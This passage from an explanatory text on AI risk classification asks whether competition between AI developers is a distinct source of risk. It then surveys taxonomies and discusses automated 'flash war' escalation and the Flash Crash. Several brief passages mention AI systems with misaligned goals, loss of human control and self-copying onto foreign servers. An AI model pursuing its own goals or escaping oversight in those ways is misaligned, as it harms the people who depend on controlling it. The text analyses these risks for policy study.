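The textbook's website also has a short page, *AI Race*, that summarizes the category more narrowly. It describes militaries and corporations handing excessive power to AI under competitive pressure, which could lead to large-scale wars, mass unemployment and the eventual loss of human control over economies and military systems. The summary omits terrorists and leaked pathogens, and companies that skimp on safety testing appear only in a review question below it. Without these, the race looks much more like a separate danger than it does in the seven items from 2023.

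## Tests for whether a race is a separate source of risk

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) gives a firmer reason than Yampolskiy's grid for treating competition as its own category. At the time, most writers divided the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who abused a system or the system that misbehaved. Policy then concentrates on that step too, for example through ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for culprits.

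Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to look further back in the causal chain, at what they called structure. Structural risk comes from the incentives and relations among actors, rather than from one actor's malice or one system's fault. Their historical example is the European railways of 1914. Armies depended on timetables so tightly interlocked that a government had to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, this helped turn a crisis into a world war, even though the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered.

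### Two directions of influence

AI could change the situation leaders face in ways that pressure even competent and well-meaning ones to take risks. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is nuclear deterrence. A nuclear state can deter a surprise attack as long as enough of its weapons would survive to strike back, which strategists call a second-strike capability. AI that analyzes sensor data might let an enemy find the state's hidden submarines and missiles. In a crisis, a government that fears losing its weapons has a reason to escalate first, even if it only wants to defend itself. Any fighting that followed need not involve AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say it remains to be seen how plausible this scenario is.

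The structure can also change how people build and use AI. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars hit and killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected her early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, although commentators had blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that oversensitive braking would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

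Competition plays a different part in each example. At Uber it was an early cause, and the harm was an accident, as with the Ford Pinto. The accident category would cover the crash, even if it wouldn't show part of the cause. Only the nuclear scenario falls outside both accident and misuse, but it doesn't require a race to build AI, because a country that improved its sensors at its own pace and for its own reasons could frighten its rival just as much.

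Zwetsloot and Dafoe also count monopolies and the erosion of privacy among AI's possible structural effects. Both can arise without a race, and a monopoly is close to the opposite of one. Structural risk is therefore a much broader category than the AI race, and a good argument for treating structural risk as its own category isn't automatically a good argument for treating the race as one.

### A perspective that became a category

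Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered structure as a perspective to use alongside accident and misuse, but other writers made it a third category. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), for example, lists all three kinds of risk side by side.

In a 2022 forum post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone argue that any risk can be looked at structurally, so it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. They suggest asking instead how much incentives contribute to a particular risk, or whether changing those incentives would reduce it more than other measures would.

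Clarke and Whittlestone also note which of their examples require ill intent or incompetence. The Uber crash involved some incompetence. If researchers publish a language model to build their reputations and propagandists use it to spread falsehoods, the propagandists have the ill intent. The nuclear scenario requires neither, and the same is true of stories in which capable, well-meaning people hand more and more control to AI because they can't otherwise keep up with their economic and military rivals. Those stories come closest to describing a catastrophe caused by a race alone. But Clarke and Whittlestone call them "alignment failure stories", so they may still depend on AI systems having the wrong goals.

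In a later comment on the post, Clarke was less enthusiastic about the vocabulary. Harm can come from ill intent, incompetence or incentives, and often comes from a complicated mix. One could label each risk by what mostly causes it, but Clarke thought it was unclear what "mostly" would mean and doubted that the labels were needed.

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) objects to the older pair of labels for a different reason. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk.) He thinks "accident" suggests that nobody could have seen the harm coming, which excuses careless developers, while "misuse" suggests a villain who wanted to destroy the world. Almost nobody wants that, but he thinks most people are selfish enough to accept some risk of it for a large personal gain. He considers the large majority of existential risk from AI structural, like climate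 change.

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" sounded more like an excuse, because it suggests that no particular person or company was in the wrong. Krueger conceded the point but still worried that talk of accidents makes people think developers just need to be more careful, when incentives will keep pushing them to be less careful.

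Shah and Krueger can both be right, because someone can be to blame for a harm even if a replacement would have been tempted to do the same. Boeing deserved the blame, and its rivalry with Airbus would have put pressure on whoever ran the company.

Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, develops the structural perspective into three categories. In the first, the risk starts with existing incentives or norms, as when a race leads a developer to release an untested model. In the second, it starts with an AI system, as when better sensors unsettle nuclear deterrence. The third covers feedback loops, in which states that distrust each other invest in AI, this intensifies competition between companies, and the companies' progress gives the states more to fear. Kilian's example is American limits on selling advanced chips to China, which created a black market and sped up China's own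 chip production.

The loop is a useful addition because it explains how a race can speed up even if nobody new joins. But Kilian's framework treats the race as both an existing cause and a loop, and Kilian admits that sorting risks this way is "somewhat of a chicken-and-egg problem". Kilian also thinks most AI risks have structural underpinnings, which may be true but doesn't settle whether a race should be its own category.

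### Four tests

Writers who call competition a separate risk may mean that it can cause a catastrophe on its own, that it affects the risk of one, that it needs its own remedies, or that no single actor is at fault. Each claim needs its own test.

The *removal test* is whether competition could still lead to a catastrophe if misuse, misalignment and organizational failure were all absent. Zwetsloot and Dafoe come close to this test when they say that AI could harm society even without accidents or obvious misuse. If the answer is yes, a list containing only malicious use, organizational risks and rogue AI is incomplete. A no is less informative, because something can fail the test and still be a source of risk. The landlord from the earlier example is one, even though there would be no fire without the arsonist he paid.

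The answer also depends on what counts as misuse. In the discussion under Krueger's post, the researcher Steven Byrnes imagines a war in which both sides use AGI and humanity dies in the crossfire. The generals meant to kill enemy soldiers, so a strict reader could call this misuse and exclude every war by definition. Byrnes doesn't think either side was necessarily misusing AI. The test is more useful on his reading, because a government that fights in the belief that it is under attack isn't automatically misusing AI.

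The *single-developer test* is whether the harm would still happen if the developer had no rivals. If so, competition isn't necessary for the harm. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) argues that AI organizations may drift toward failure without negligence or malice, even while completing every safety process. This drift is structural in the broad sense, but it isn't evidence about races because a developer without competitors could drift too.

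The single-developer test shows whether competition made a difference, but it can't separate a risk source from a risk factor, because removing either one can prevent the harm. Without the dry weather, for example, the match might have gone out. It can also be hard to work out what would have happened without rivals. The Uber engineers worried about their own boss as well as other companies, but the boss's doubts about the unit reportedly came from its poor market prospects.

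The *remedy test* is whether some measure works only on competition. For example, two companies could agree to delay their releases by the same three months, which would not make either company more competent or either model inherently safer. If such a measure would help, policymakers have a reason to treat competition separately. This wouldn't prove that competition starts catastrophes, because a measure that only reduces a risk factor can still be worth taking, as clearing dry brush often is for preventing wildfires.

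*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, concludes that technical safeguards in models can't resolve structural dynamics such as economies of scale in computing, and assigns these to competition policy, labour protections and governance. Competition policy gives another reason to keep "structural" and "race" risks apart, because it usually tries to protect or increase competition, which may be the right answer to a monopoly but could make a race worse.

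The *responsibility test* asks whether any one actor could have prevented the harm by behaving better. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) includes this test in its definition, counting a harm as structural if changing one person's behaviour or fixing one system would not have been enough to prevent it.

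A case can fail this test even if nobody can identify a culprit. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes how teams and levels of management can share responsibility for an AI system until nobody is answerable for the result. Even then, someone involved may have been able to prevent it.

### A leak and an empty aquifer

Suppose a company has built a model that is very good at breaking into the software that runs power stations. It plans three months of security work before release, but a rival announces a launch and the company releases its model after three weeks. Criminals steal an unrestricted copy through a flaw that the full three months of work would have caught. They use it to black out much of a continent in midwinter, and more than a million people die. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same commercial pressure to cut testing short.

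In the other case, dozens of farming companies draw on the same underground water. Each lets AI decide what to plant and how much to pump, because companies that don't are undercut by those that do. The systems do exactly what their owners want, which is to grow as much as possible at the lowest cost. Every company can see that the water is running out, but if one pumped less, the others would take what it left. The aquifer would have lasted sixty years, but the companies empty it in eight, before the region's governments can agree on a limit. Harvests collapse and more than a million people starve.

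Nothing like the second case has happened with AI. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that let AI systems act on other software, describes the structural risks of such systems as "mostly theoretical" so far.

| Test | Leaked model | Empty aquifer |
|---|---|---|
| Removal: could it happen without misuse, misalignment or organizational failure? | No | Yes |
| Single-developer: would it happen without rivals? | Probably not | Probably not |
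| Remedy: would a measure aimed only at competition help? | Yes, a joint delay, though better security would also have worked | Yes, a joint limit on pumping |
| Responsibility: could one actor have prevented it? | Yes, the company or the criminals | No single farming company could |

The tests give conflicting results for the leak. It needed criminals and a skipped review, and the company could have prevented it by keeping to its plan, so the removal and responsibility tests count against calling the race a separate source. But the company would probably have finished its review without a rival, and a joint delay would have given it time to do so. Someone who looked only at these last two results would conclude that the race was the problem.

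All four tests point toward competition in the aquifer case, but two of the answers need qualifying. A single owner of the whole aquifer would have reason to make the water last, but a short-sighted one might drain it anyway. A government with authority over the whole region could have limited the pumping, so the responsibility test gives a different answer if regulators count as actors. It seems better to exclude them, because otherwise almost any harm that companies cause together would count as one official's fault.

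Krueger's complaint about the old labels also applies to the aquifer example. The companies knew what their pumping would do, so "accident" is a poor word for the famine, but none of them wanted it.

Which test to use depends on the decision. The removal test helps someone who wants to know whether obedient AI, well-run companies and good defences against criminals would be enough. Those safeguards would have prevented the leak, but the aquifer would still have been emptied, and more capable AI would have emptied it sooner.

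The single-developer test is relevant to proposals to merge rival projects or let one pull far ahead. A lone actor would probably have done less damage in both hypothetical cases, but neither case includes the dangers of concentrating so much power in one place.

A legislator choosing between measures needs the remedy test. For the leak, the legislator can weigh a joint delay against better security. For the aquifer, no single company can make an equivalent fix, so the legislator can only choose among ways of restraining all of them.

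The responsibility test matters to a court assigning liability and to an engineer deciding whether to sign off on the early release. An engineer at the company with the leaked model might have saved a million lives by refusing, while a farm manager who turned off the pumps would have lost the farm and saved almost nobody.

### If every harm has incentives behind it

A critic could object that incentives contribute to every kind of harm. The criminals who stole the model had a motive, and perhaps somebody paid them. The night shift at Chernobyl had to satisfy its superiors. If "structural" means only that incentives contributed to the harm, the category is useless because it excludes nothing.

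Critch and Russell (2023) say in *TASRA*, their taxonomy of AI risks, that a taxonomy is useful only if it reveals new risks or recommends helpful interventions. They give the example of dividing all risks by whether the day of the month is a prime number, which would classify every risk but teach nobody anything.

The objection does little to weaken the use of structure as a perspective on risk. A doctor can ask every patient about diet without claiming that diet causes every disease. Clarke and Whittlestone would agree with the critic that a structural view can apply to any risk.

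The objection is much stronger against structure as a category than against the race, and asking about rivals instead of incentives in general answers it. Chernobyl had no competitors, so the single-developer test excludes it, whatever incentives its staff had. The responsibility test excludes the Uber crash if one engineer could have left the car's emergency braking on. A lone fanatic who releases a virus also has motives, but an agreement among AI companies to slow down would not change them. The agreement might still prevent him from getting a useful tool, in which case the race is a risk factor for his attack.

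Under this narrower meaning, Krueger's and Kilian's broad claims give less support to treating the race as a separate category. If most AI risk is structural because incentives shape nearly everything developers do, much of it could remain after a race ended. A monopolist would still have incentives such as profits for the company and promotions for its managers.

The boundary is still vague. Suppose the rival's launch had shortened the company's security review by two days instead of by about ten weeks. Competition would then have caused the leak only if the reviewers would have found the flaw in those two days, which nobody could know.

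## Where other taxonomies put competition

AI risk taxonomies published since 2023 classify competition in several ways. Some give it its own heading, while others treat it as a condition that worsens every other risk, fold it into a broader class, or list only the wars and crises it might produce. Much of this variation comes from the lists' different purposes, so two authors can classify competition differently without disagreeing about its effects.

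### Lists with a heading for competition

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) extracts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier documents and builds a taxonomy with seven domains and 24 subdomains. Subdomain 6.4, "Competitive dynamics", is in the domain of socioeconomic and environmental harm, which also includes governance failure. It covers developers or "state-like actors" that rush to develop, deploy and apply AI for strategic or economic advantage, "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems".

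Slattery and colleagues added the subdomain because the taxonomy they started from didn't cover it. That taxonomy, published in 2022 by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, divided language-model risks into six areas, such as discrimination, misinformation and malicious uses. When Slattery's team tried to sort their database into it, competitive dynamics and other failures of governance were among the most common risks that didn't fit, along with security flaws and failures of AI systems themselves. Weidinger's team was studying what a language model might do to people, so their taxonomy didn't include a race between the companies that make the models.

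The repository also has a taxonomy of causes, which sorts risks by whether a human or an AI caused them, whether the harm was intended, and whether it arose before or after deployment. Slattery and colleagues adapted it from Yampolskiy's grid, and like the grid, it has no category for competition. Competition appears only in the taxonomy of domains, which is supposed to classify risks by their effects, yet the definition of 6.4 describes a cause. The only effect it includes is that someone releases an unsafe system, and the harm that system then does to people would fall under another subdomain.

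The repository's heading is also much narrower than the one in the 2023 overview. The overview's heading includes a military arms race in which states let AI run cyberattacks or drone swarms, while the repository puts autonomous weapons under malicious actors, on the grounds that using them is usually a deliberate human decision. The repository gives job losses their own subdomain. It puts organizations that hand control to AI to stay competitive under "Loss of human agency and autonomy", and selection pressures among AIs under "Multi-agent risks".

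When Slattery's team coded the 2023 overview, they found material for six subdomains, including competitive dynamics but not loss of human agency or the decline of employment. Those two are where a reader would look for the automated economy, the overview's best candidate for a catastrophe caused by competition alone. It may be missing there because a single reviewer put each risk only in the subdomain that fitted best, so the coding could easily miss some of the dangers in an entry that mentioned several.

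Some of the harms the repository lists under competition could occur without any competitors. Its longer description of 6.4 repeats a point from Critch and Russell, that developers focused on profit may let their products cause pollution, mental illness or misinformation, much as fossil fuel companies have. A monopolist could do the same, so by the single-developer test this is a risk of indifference, although a race would make it worse.

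The other list that gives competition a separate heading is in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect people and organizations to stay in control of AI, and they discuss arms races alongside accidents, misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. They define an arms race as a scenario in which competitors "deploy increasingly powerful AI with inadequate oversight and control", so that riskier competitors drive out safer ones.

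Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about races to deploy AI than about races to invent better methods. They exclude military AI because it involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis. That leaves mostly the part of the overview about companies that neglect safety for profit, and Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned there with accidents. Their precedents are American steamboats, mines, meatpacking plants and garment factories, where owners could save money on safety because workers and customers suffered the consequences.

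The essay separates arms races from accidents because they need different remedies. Better engineering can prevent an accident at one company, but it doesn't help a careful company that is losing customers to a careless one. Rules that make every company pay for the harm it causes do help, and Narayanan and Kapoor think such rules would end the race.

They also think the problem varies too much between industries for a general remedy. Among self-driving car companies, the safer ones have been more successful. Cruise was more aggressive than Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind, while Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. In social media, by contrast, TikTok put pressure on its rivals to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and neither customers nor regulators did much to punish careless companies, because it is very hard to prove that an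 algorithm harmed anyone.

Narayanan and Kapoor believe the link between safety and success in self-driving cars is causal. Four companies are weak evidence for that, especially since they concede it was too early to say how much Tesla's approach would hurt it. The contrast with social media is more persuasive, because it would explain why competition is dangerous in one industry and fairly harmless in another. If they are right, "AI race" is too coarse a category, even though they use it as a heading.

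Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about competition between countries, because a government that lets companies deploy unsafe AI mostly endangers its own people and so has little to gain by being more reckless than its neighbours. They compare this with nuclear technology, where states raced to build weapons but not power stations. The comparison works for accidents that harm only the country where they happen, but less well for a laboratory leak that starts a pandemic or a system that copies itself onto servers abroad, which are the accidents most likely to kill a million people.

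### A condition that worsens other risks

*Frontier AI: Capabilities and Risks* takes a different approach. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published this discussion paper in October 2023, shortly before the first international AI safety summit. The paper sorts the dangers into societal harms, misuse and loss of control, but first discusses "cross-cutting risk factors" that could aggravate all three. One is that developers may have too little incentive to invest in safety, since a company that adopts strict standards on its own may lose ground to its rivals. Others include the lack of established safety standards and the difficulty of evaluating new models.

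The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025 by an expert panel chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has a similar structure. It groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The systemic risks include labour market disruption and the concentration of AI development in a few countries. Competitive pressure appears later, among the challenges that make these risks hard to manage. The 2026 edition keeps the three groups and again treats competitive pressure as an obstacle to managing risk.

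The repository's coding fits this reading. Slattery and colleagues marked no competitive-dynamics risk in the 2025 report or the British department's 2023 paper. Both documents discuss competition, but neither presents it as a risk, which is what the coders were looking for.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* draws the distinction most explicitly. Its three main categories are misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, and it lists race dynamics first among five "risk amplifiers". The other four are accidents, indifference, collective action problems and unpredictability. Two of these amplifiers, race dynamics and accidents, were among the four "risk sources" in the 2023 overview.

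This contradicts the overview less than it seems to. The systemic category covers mass unemployment, concentrated power and what the paper calls enfeeblement, which is people's dependence on AI for thinking they used to do themselves. *The AI Risk Spectrum* states that these risks "don't require any single AI system to behave badly". They are close to the harms that a race might cause even if nobody meant harm and every system worked properly. The overview puts the pressure and the resulting harm under one heading, whereas the later paper calls the pressure an amplifier and the harm a systemic risk. Someone could accept both lists without changing their view of what happens when companies compete.

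The drawback of this separation is that if a race pushes people into depending on AI, calling the race an amplifier hides the fact that it started the process. The paper partly allows for this by stating that most real cases will combine several categories. It also lists race dynamics and collective action problems separately, which is odd because a race is itself a collective action problem.

### Structural risk, war and instability

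In a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues name four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They don't list competition separately, but a harm that came from competitors reacting to one another would count as structural under their definition.

The paper then concentrates on misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues explain that structural risks are a large and varied group, and that a developer can do less about them because they often require new norms or institutions. This is a judgement about who should address structural risks, not about how large those risks might be.

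Writers on national security usually start from outcomes. *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, lists wonder weapons, systemic shifts in power, nonexperts who can build weapons of mass destruction, artificial entities with agency, and instability. A race is relevant to at least three of these, most directly instability, because states and companies competing for AGI might set off a crisis even if nobody ever builds it.

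The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organization that campaigns against building superintelligence, sorts outcomes similarly. Its research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) covers loss of control, misuse, war, and permanent authoritarian rule, and a race could lead to any of them. Unlike the 2023 overview, the agenda lists war separately.

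Hendrycks changed his scheme when he wrote for a national security audience. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes three threats to national security: strategic competition between states, terrorism, and loss of control. The list drops organizational risk and the corporate race as categories, and keeps only the part of the AI race that involves rivalry between governments.

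The strategy that Hendrycks and his new co-authors propose has three parts: nonproliferation, deterrence by sabotage, and competitiveness, which includes making more AI chips domestically. The 2023 overview treated competition as a source of risk, while the new strategy includes it among the remedies. These positions are compatible because a country can want its own chip factories without wanting to rush to superintelligence, and the plan's deterrence is meant to discourage that rush. Since "competition" can refer to either chip production or the rush, an entry with only that name gives a policymaker very little information.

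### Sorting by who is accountable

Critch and Russell's 2023 taxonomy has no entry for competition because it sorts risks by accountability. Critch and Russell ask whose actions led to the harm, whether those people acted together, and whether they meant to cause it. The six resulting types are diffusion of responsibility, effects bigger than expected, effects worse than expected, wilful indifference, criminal weaponization and state weaponization.

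A race could contribute to harm in any of these categories. The criminals' use of a stolen model to black out a continent would count as criminal weaponization, even if a race had rushed the company that built the model. The empty aquifer is closer to diffusion of responsibility, since no single farming company emptied it. An arms race that ended in an attack would count as state weaponization.

The scheme covers catastrophes that nobody in particular caused, which many lists of misuse and accidents would miss. It spreads the results of competition over so many types that readers can't use it to work out how much of the total danger would disappear if companies stopped competing, though Critch and Russell did not set out to answer that question.

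### A list that leaves competition out

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter names four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Competition is not among them. The chapter also lists possible sources of risk for developers to consider, but these are mainly a model's capabilities, its tendencies, and the way people release and use it.

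| Document | Date | Main headings | Place of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | June 2023 | Malicious use, AI race, organizational risks, rogue AIs | One of four headings |
| Critch and Russell | June 2023 | Six types, from diffusion of responsibility to state weaponization | No heading; can contribute to any type |
| UK government discussion paper | October 2023 | Societal harms, misuse, loss of control | Cross-cutting risk factor |
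| International AI Safety Report | January 2025 | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks | Challenge for risk management |
| RAND | February 2025 | Five national security problems | Mostly within instability |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | March 2025 | Strategic competition, terrorism, loss of control | A heading, for states only |
| Shah and colleagues | April 2025 | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks | Within structural risks |
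| Narayanan and Kapoor | April 2025 | Accidents, arms races, misuse, misalignment, systemic risks | A heading, without military AI |
| MIRI | May 2025 | Loss of control, misuse, war, authoritarian lock-in | A route to the outcomes |
| EU Code of Practice | July 2025 | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, manipulation | Not among the named risks |
| *The AI Risk Spectrum* | September 2025 | Misuse, misalignment, systemic risks | One of five amplifiers |
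| International AI Safety Report | February 2026 | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks | Obstacle to managing risk |
| Slattery and colleagues | March 2026 | Seven domains, 24 subdomains | Subdomain 6.4 |

### What each list is for

The EU Code sets out what a company should check before releasing a particular model. The company can test whether the model helps a novice make a nerve agent, and hold it back if it does. It can't measure competition by testing the model or remove it with a safeguard, so adding "AI race" to the Code's four risks would create more paperwork and leave the company with little it could do about the risk. The same reasoning explains why Shah and colleagues set structural risks aside in a paper about technical methods.

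A government can act on competition through regulation, a national project or talks with another state. The RAND, MIRI and Hendrycks et al. (2025) papers are all about what governments should do, and rivalry between states is prominent in all three.

A document's purpose explains why it leaves competition out better than it explains exactly where competition goes when it is included. The British paper and the International AI Safety Reports were also written mainly for governments, but they left competition off their lists of risks. One likely reason is that they were meant to summarize evidence about harms, and it is easier to collect evidence about a cyberattack than about the pressure that led someone to release the tool behind it. Standards bodies also differ. Slattery and colleagues found competitive dynamics in a 2024 document from TC260, a Chinese standards committee, but not in one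 from NIST, its American counterpart.

The argument that a single developer has no use for the category also has a weakness, because a developer controls how it responds to its rivals even though it doesn't control them. A regulator could ask a developer whether it had shortened any safety tests after a competitor's launch, and the developer could answer. The Code could therefore have included competition as a question about the developer's conduct, even if it made no sense as a property of a model.

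### What the number of lists can show

About 21 percent of the documents that Slattery and colleagues reviewed mention competitive dynamics, a subdomain that accounts for about 1 percent of the risks in the database. Sixty percent of the documents mention cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, and 49 percent mention AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human goals. The two figures for competition imply that a document that mentions it usually contains about one entry on it.

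These figures are a reasonable guide to what risk taxonomies have covered, but poor evidence about whether competition deserves a category. Slattery's team excluded documents that dealt only with sources of risk or with a single kind of risk, which would rule out a paper devoted to the AI race. Thirteen of the included documents were specifically about large language models, and the reason for leaving a race out of Weidinger's list applies to them too. Both choices are sensible for a database of broad taxonomies, but they probably make competition look rarer than it is in the literature as a whole.

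Other features of the data could make the category look better supported than it is. The repository's longer description of competitive dynamics cites the 2023 overview four times, more than any other document. By November 2025 the overview had 225 citations on Google Scholar. Authors who read it and then listed the race as a separate risk did not reach that conclusion independently. Their agreement is still some evidence for the category, since they could have left it out, but it is weaker evidence than the same number of independent lists would be.

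Only 7 percent of the documents cover risks from several AI systems interacting, and 3 percent cover the welfare of AI systems. Slattery and colleagues reasonably treat these low numbers as possible gaps that future taxonomies could fill, but the numbers would be the same if most authors had considered these categories and rejected them. The repository also does not record how likely or severe any risk is. The 2026 survey of 272 experts was meant to fill that gap by asking for judgements on the repository's categories.

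Even an accurate count of the taxonomies that include competition would combine several different reasons for including it. Narayanan and Kapoor give arms races a heading, although the harm they describe would fail the removal test because it comes from companies that deploy unsafe products. *The AI Risk Spectrum* has no main category for competition but describes systemic harms that might pass the test. Counting the first as support for a separate risk and the second as opposition would therefore roughly reverse what each one's description of the harm implies.

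## Automated warfare and escalation too fast for people to stop

A flash war is a conflict that automated systems escalate faster than people can intervene. It is the most sudden of the dangers that the 2023 overview lists under the AI race. Unlike a deliberate attack to stop a rival's AI programme, a flash war begins without anyone deciding to start it. No known war has begun this way, so the evidence comes from near misses, a stock market crash and simulations.

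### From faster weapons to a war nobody ordered

When weapons become faster or harder to detect, a country under attack has less time to decide how to respond. Commanders who think their officers would take too long let software make part of the decision. They have more reason to do this if they expect the enemy to do the same, because an army that waits for a person to approve each shot may lose to one that doesn't. The two sides face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each has reason to automate even though both would be better off if neither did.

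Once both sides have automated their defences, whatever one system does can set off the other, because each side's sensors watch for the other's attacks. This can happen even if the systems aren't directly connected and neither side knows how the other's software works. If one system responds to a false alarm by striking, the other side detects a real attack and retaliates, which seems to confirm the original alarm. By the time the officers on duty find out, both sides have been hit and each has evidence that the other started it.

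Hendrycks and colleagues give the standard version of this scenario in a short story called "Automated Warfare". Armies at first use AI only for advice, but they give it more influence because its plans are reliably better than their officers'. Then, as international tension rises, a new technology makes attacks faster and harder to detect. Military leaders who have insisted for years on keeping a "human in the loop" now fear losing their forces before they can respond. They know that a malfunction could start a war and would prefer that every country automated less, but they don't trust their rivals to hold back. A system then mistakenly detects an attack and retaliates at once. The war ends with devastating losses on both sides before anyone has worked out how it began.

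*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) takes the term "human in the loop" from a scale devised by Human Rights Watch. It means that people choose the targets and order the attacks. When a human is *on* the loop, the machine does both while a person supervises and can override it. The supervisor has only as long as the machine takes to act, so the power to override is of very little use if the machine acts in half a second.

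Hendrycks and colleagues give one example to show that governments are willing to automate retaliation. In 2014 a leak revealed that the US National Security Agency was developing MonsterMind, a system to detect and block cyberattacks automatically. Automatic counterattacks were only a suggestion for the future. MonsterMind is weak evidence that armies would go as far as they do in the story, because attacking another country by mistake could start a war, whereas mistakenly blocked traffic is usually a nuisance.

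Faster weapons don't always force a government to automate. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that AI's effect on nuclear stability depends fundamentally on second-strike capabilities. A government that trusts its submarines to survive an attack can take an hour to check whether an alarm is real. The pressure to automate is strongest when a surprise attack could destroy the weapons a government would need to retaliate.

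### The alarm that Petrov ignored

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off in a bunker near Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was monitoring the Soviet early-warning system, and the word "Launch" flashed on his screen (World Economic Forum, 2018). The system indicated that several American nuclear missiles were on their way. Petrov correctly judged that it was a false alarm and did not pass it on. A rare technical malfunction had caused it.

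Hendrycks and colleagues say that Soviet protocol treated such a warning as a real attack, and that a nuclear counterstrike would probably have followed if Petrov had reported it. Nobody can know that, since his superiors could also have doubted the warning. Petrov's case still differs from the story, because software that followed the protocol would have treated the alarm as an attack.

A human decision adds a chance to stop escalation, but people can't always be relied on to take it. During the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962, American warships dropped low-explosive depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. The submarine was out of radio contact, and its crew didn't know whether a world war had begun. Two of the three officers involved, the captain and the political officer, agreed to launch a nuclear torpedo. On any other Soviet submarine in the area, their agreement would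 have been enough. The third officer, Vasili Arkhipov, commanded the whole flotilla and happened to be on board. He talked the captain out of it.

### How quickly an exchange can grow

In a simple model, escalation depends heavily on how readily each system responds. Suppose a false alarm causes one automated attack, each automated action triggers *R* responses on average, and each cycle of action and response takes ten seconds. After *n* cycles, the expected number of actions in the latest cycle is *R*ⁿ.

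| Time since the false alarm | Cycles | Expected actions in that cycle, *R* = 0.8 | Expected actions in that cycle, *R* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 6 | 0.26 | 11 |
| 2 minutes | 12 | 0.07 | 130 |
| 3 minutes | 18 | 0.02 | 1,500 |
| 5 minutes | 30 | 0.001 | 190,000 |

If *R* is 0.8, the episode averages about five actions in total and soon dies out. If *R* is 1.5, the expected total after five minutes is about 575,000 actions. These values are invented, and real armies would run out of weapons and targets long before then. The important threshold is an *R* of 1, below which each round of fighting is smaller on average than the one before, and above which each round is larger.

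A few harmless false alarms would not prove that *R* is below 1. Suppose *R* is 1.5 and the number of responses follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent events. About 42 percent of false alarms would then die out on their own. Two in a row would do so about one time in six, and a government that had seen both might conclude that its systems were safe.

If officers have to approve every response, a cycle might take ten minutes instead of ten seconds, which leaves time to call the other side. But if they approve everything the software recommends, *R* stays at 1.5 and the same war takes five hours instead of five minutes. To make the exchange shrink, they would have to reject more than a third of the responses.

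Both sides could also agree to halt all automatic action after a fixed time. About 32 actions would occur before a halt at one minute, and about 4,400 before a halt at three minutes.

One country could stop the escalation alone. Responses alternate between the two sides, so if the enemy averages 1.5 responses to each attack, the exchange will shrink as long as the country averages less than two thirds of a response. But it would have to leave many attacks unanswered. Few governments would program that in advance, because a rival that found out might be more tempted to attack.

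### What stopped the Flash Crash

The closest thing to a flash war so far is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when American stock prices collapsed and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as a feedback loop between trading algorithms that amplified ordinary market fluctuations.

The official account starts with one unusually large sale. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length from that account, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a report by the CFTC and SEC, which regulate American futures and stock markets. Prices were already volatile that afternoon, partly because of worries about Greece. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling about $4.1 billion worth of E-mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index. Its program aimed to sell the 75,000 contracts at 9 percent of the volume traded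 over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time".

High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers, and they soon began trading the contracts with one another. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds but ended up with only about 200 more than they started with. This raised the trading volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. By 2:45 p.m., offers to buy had fallen to less than 1 percent of their level that morning.

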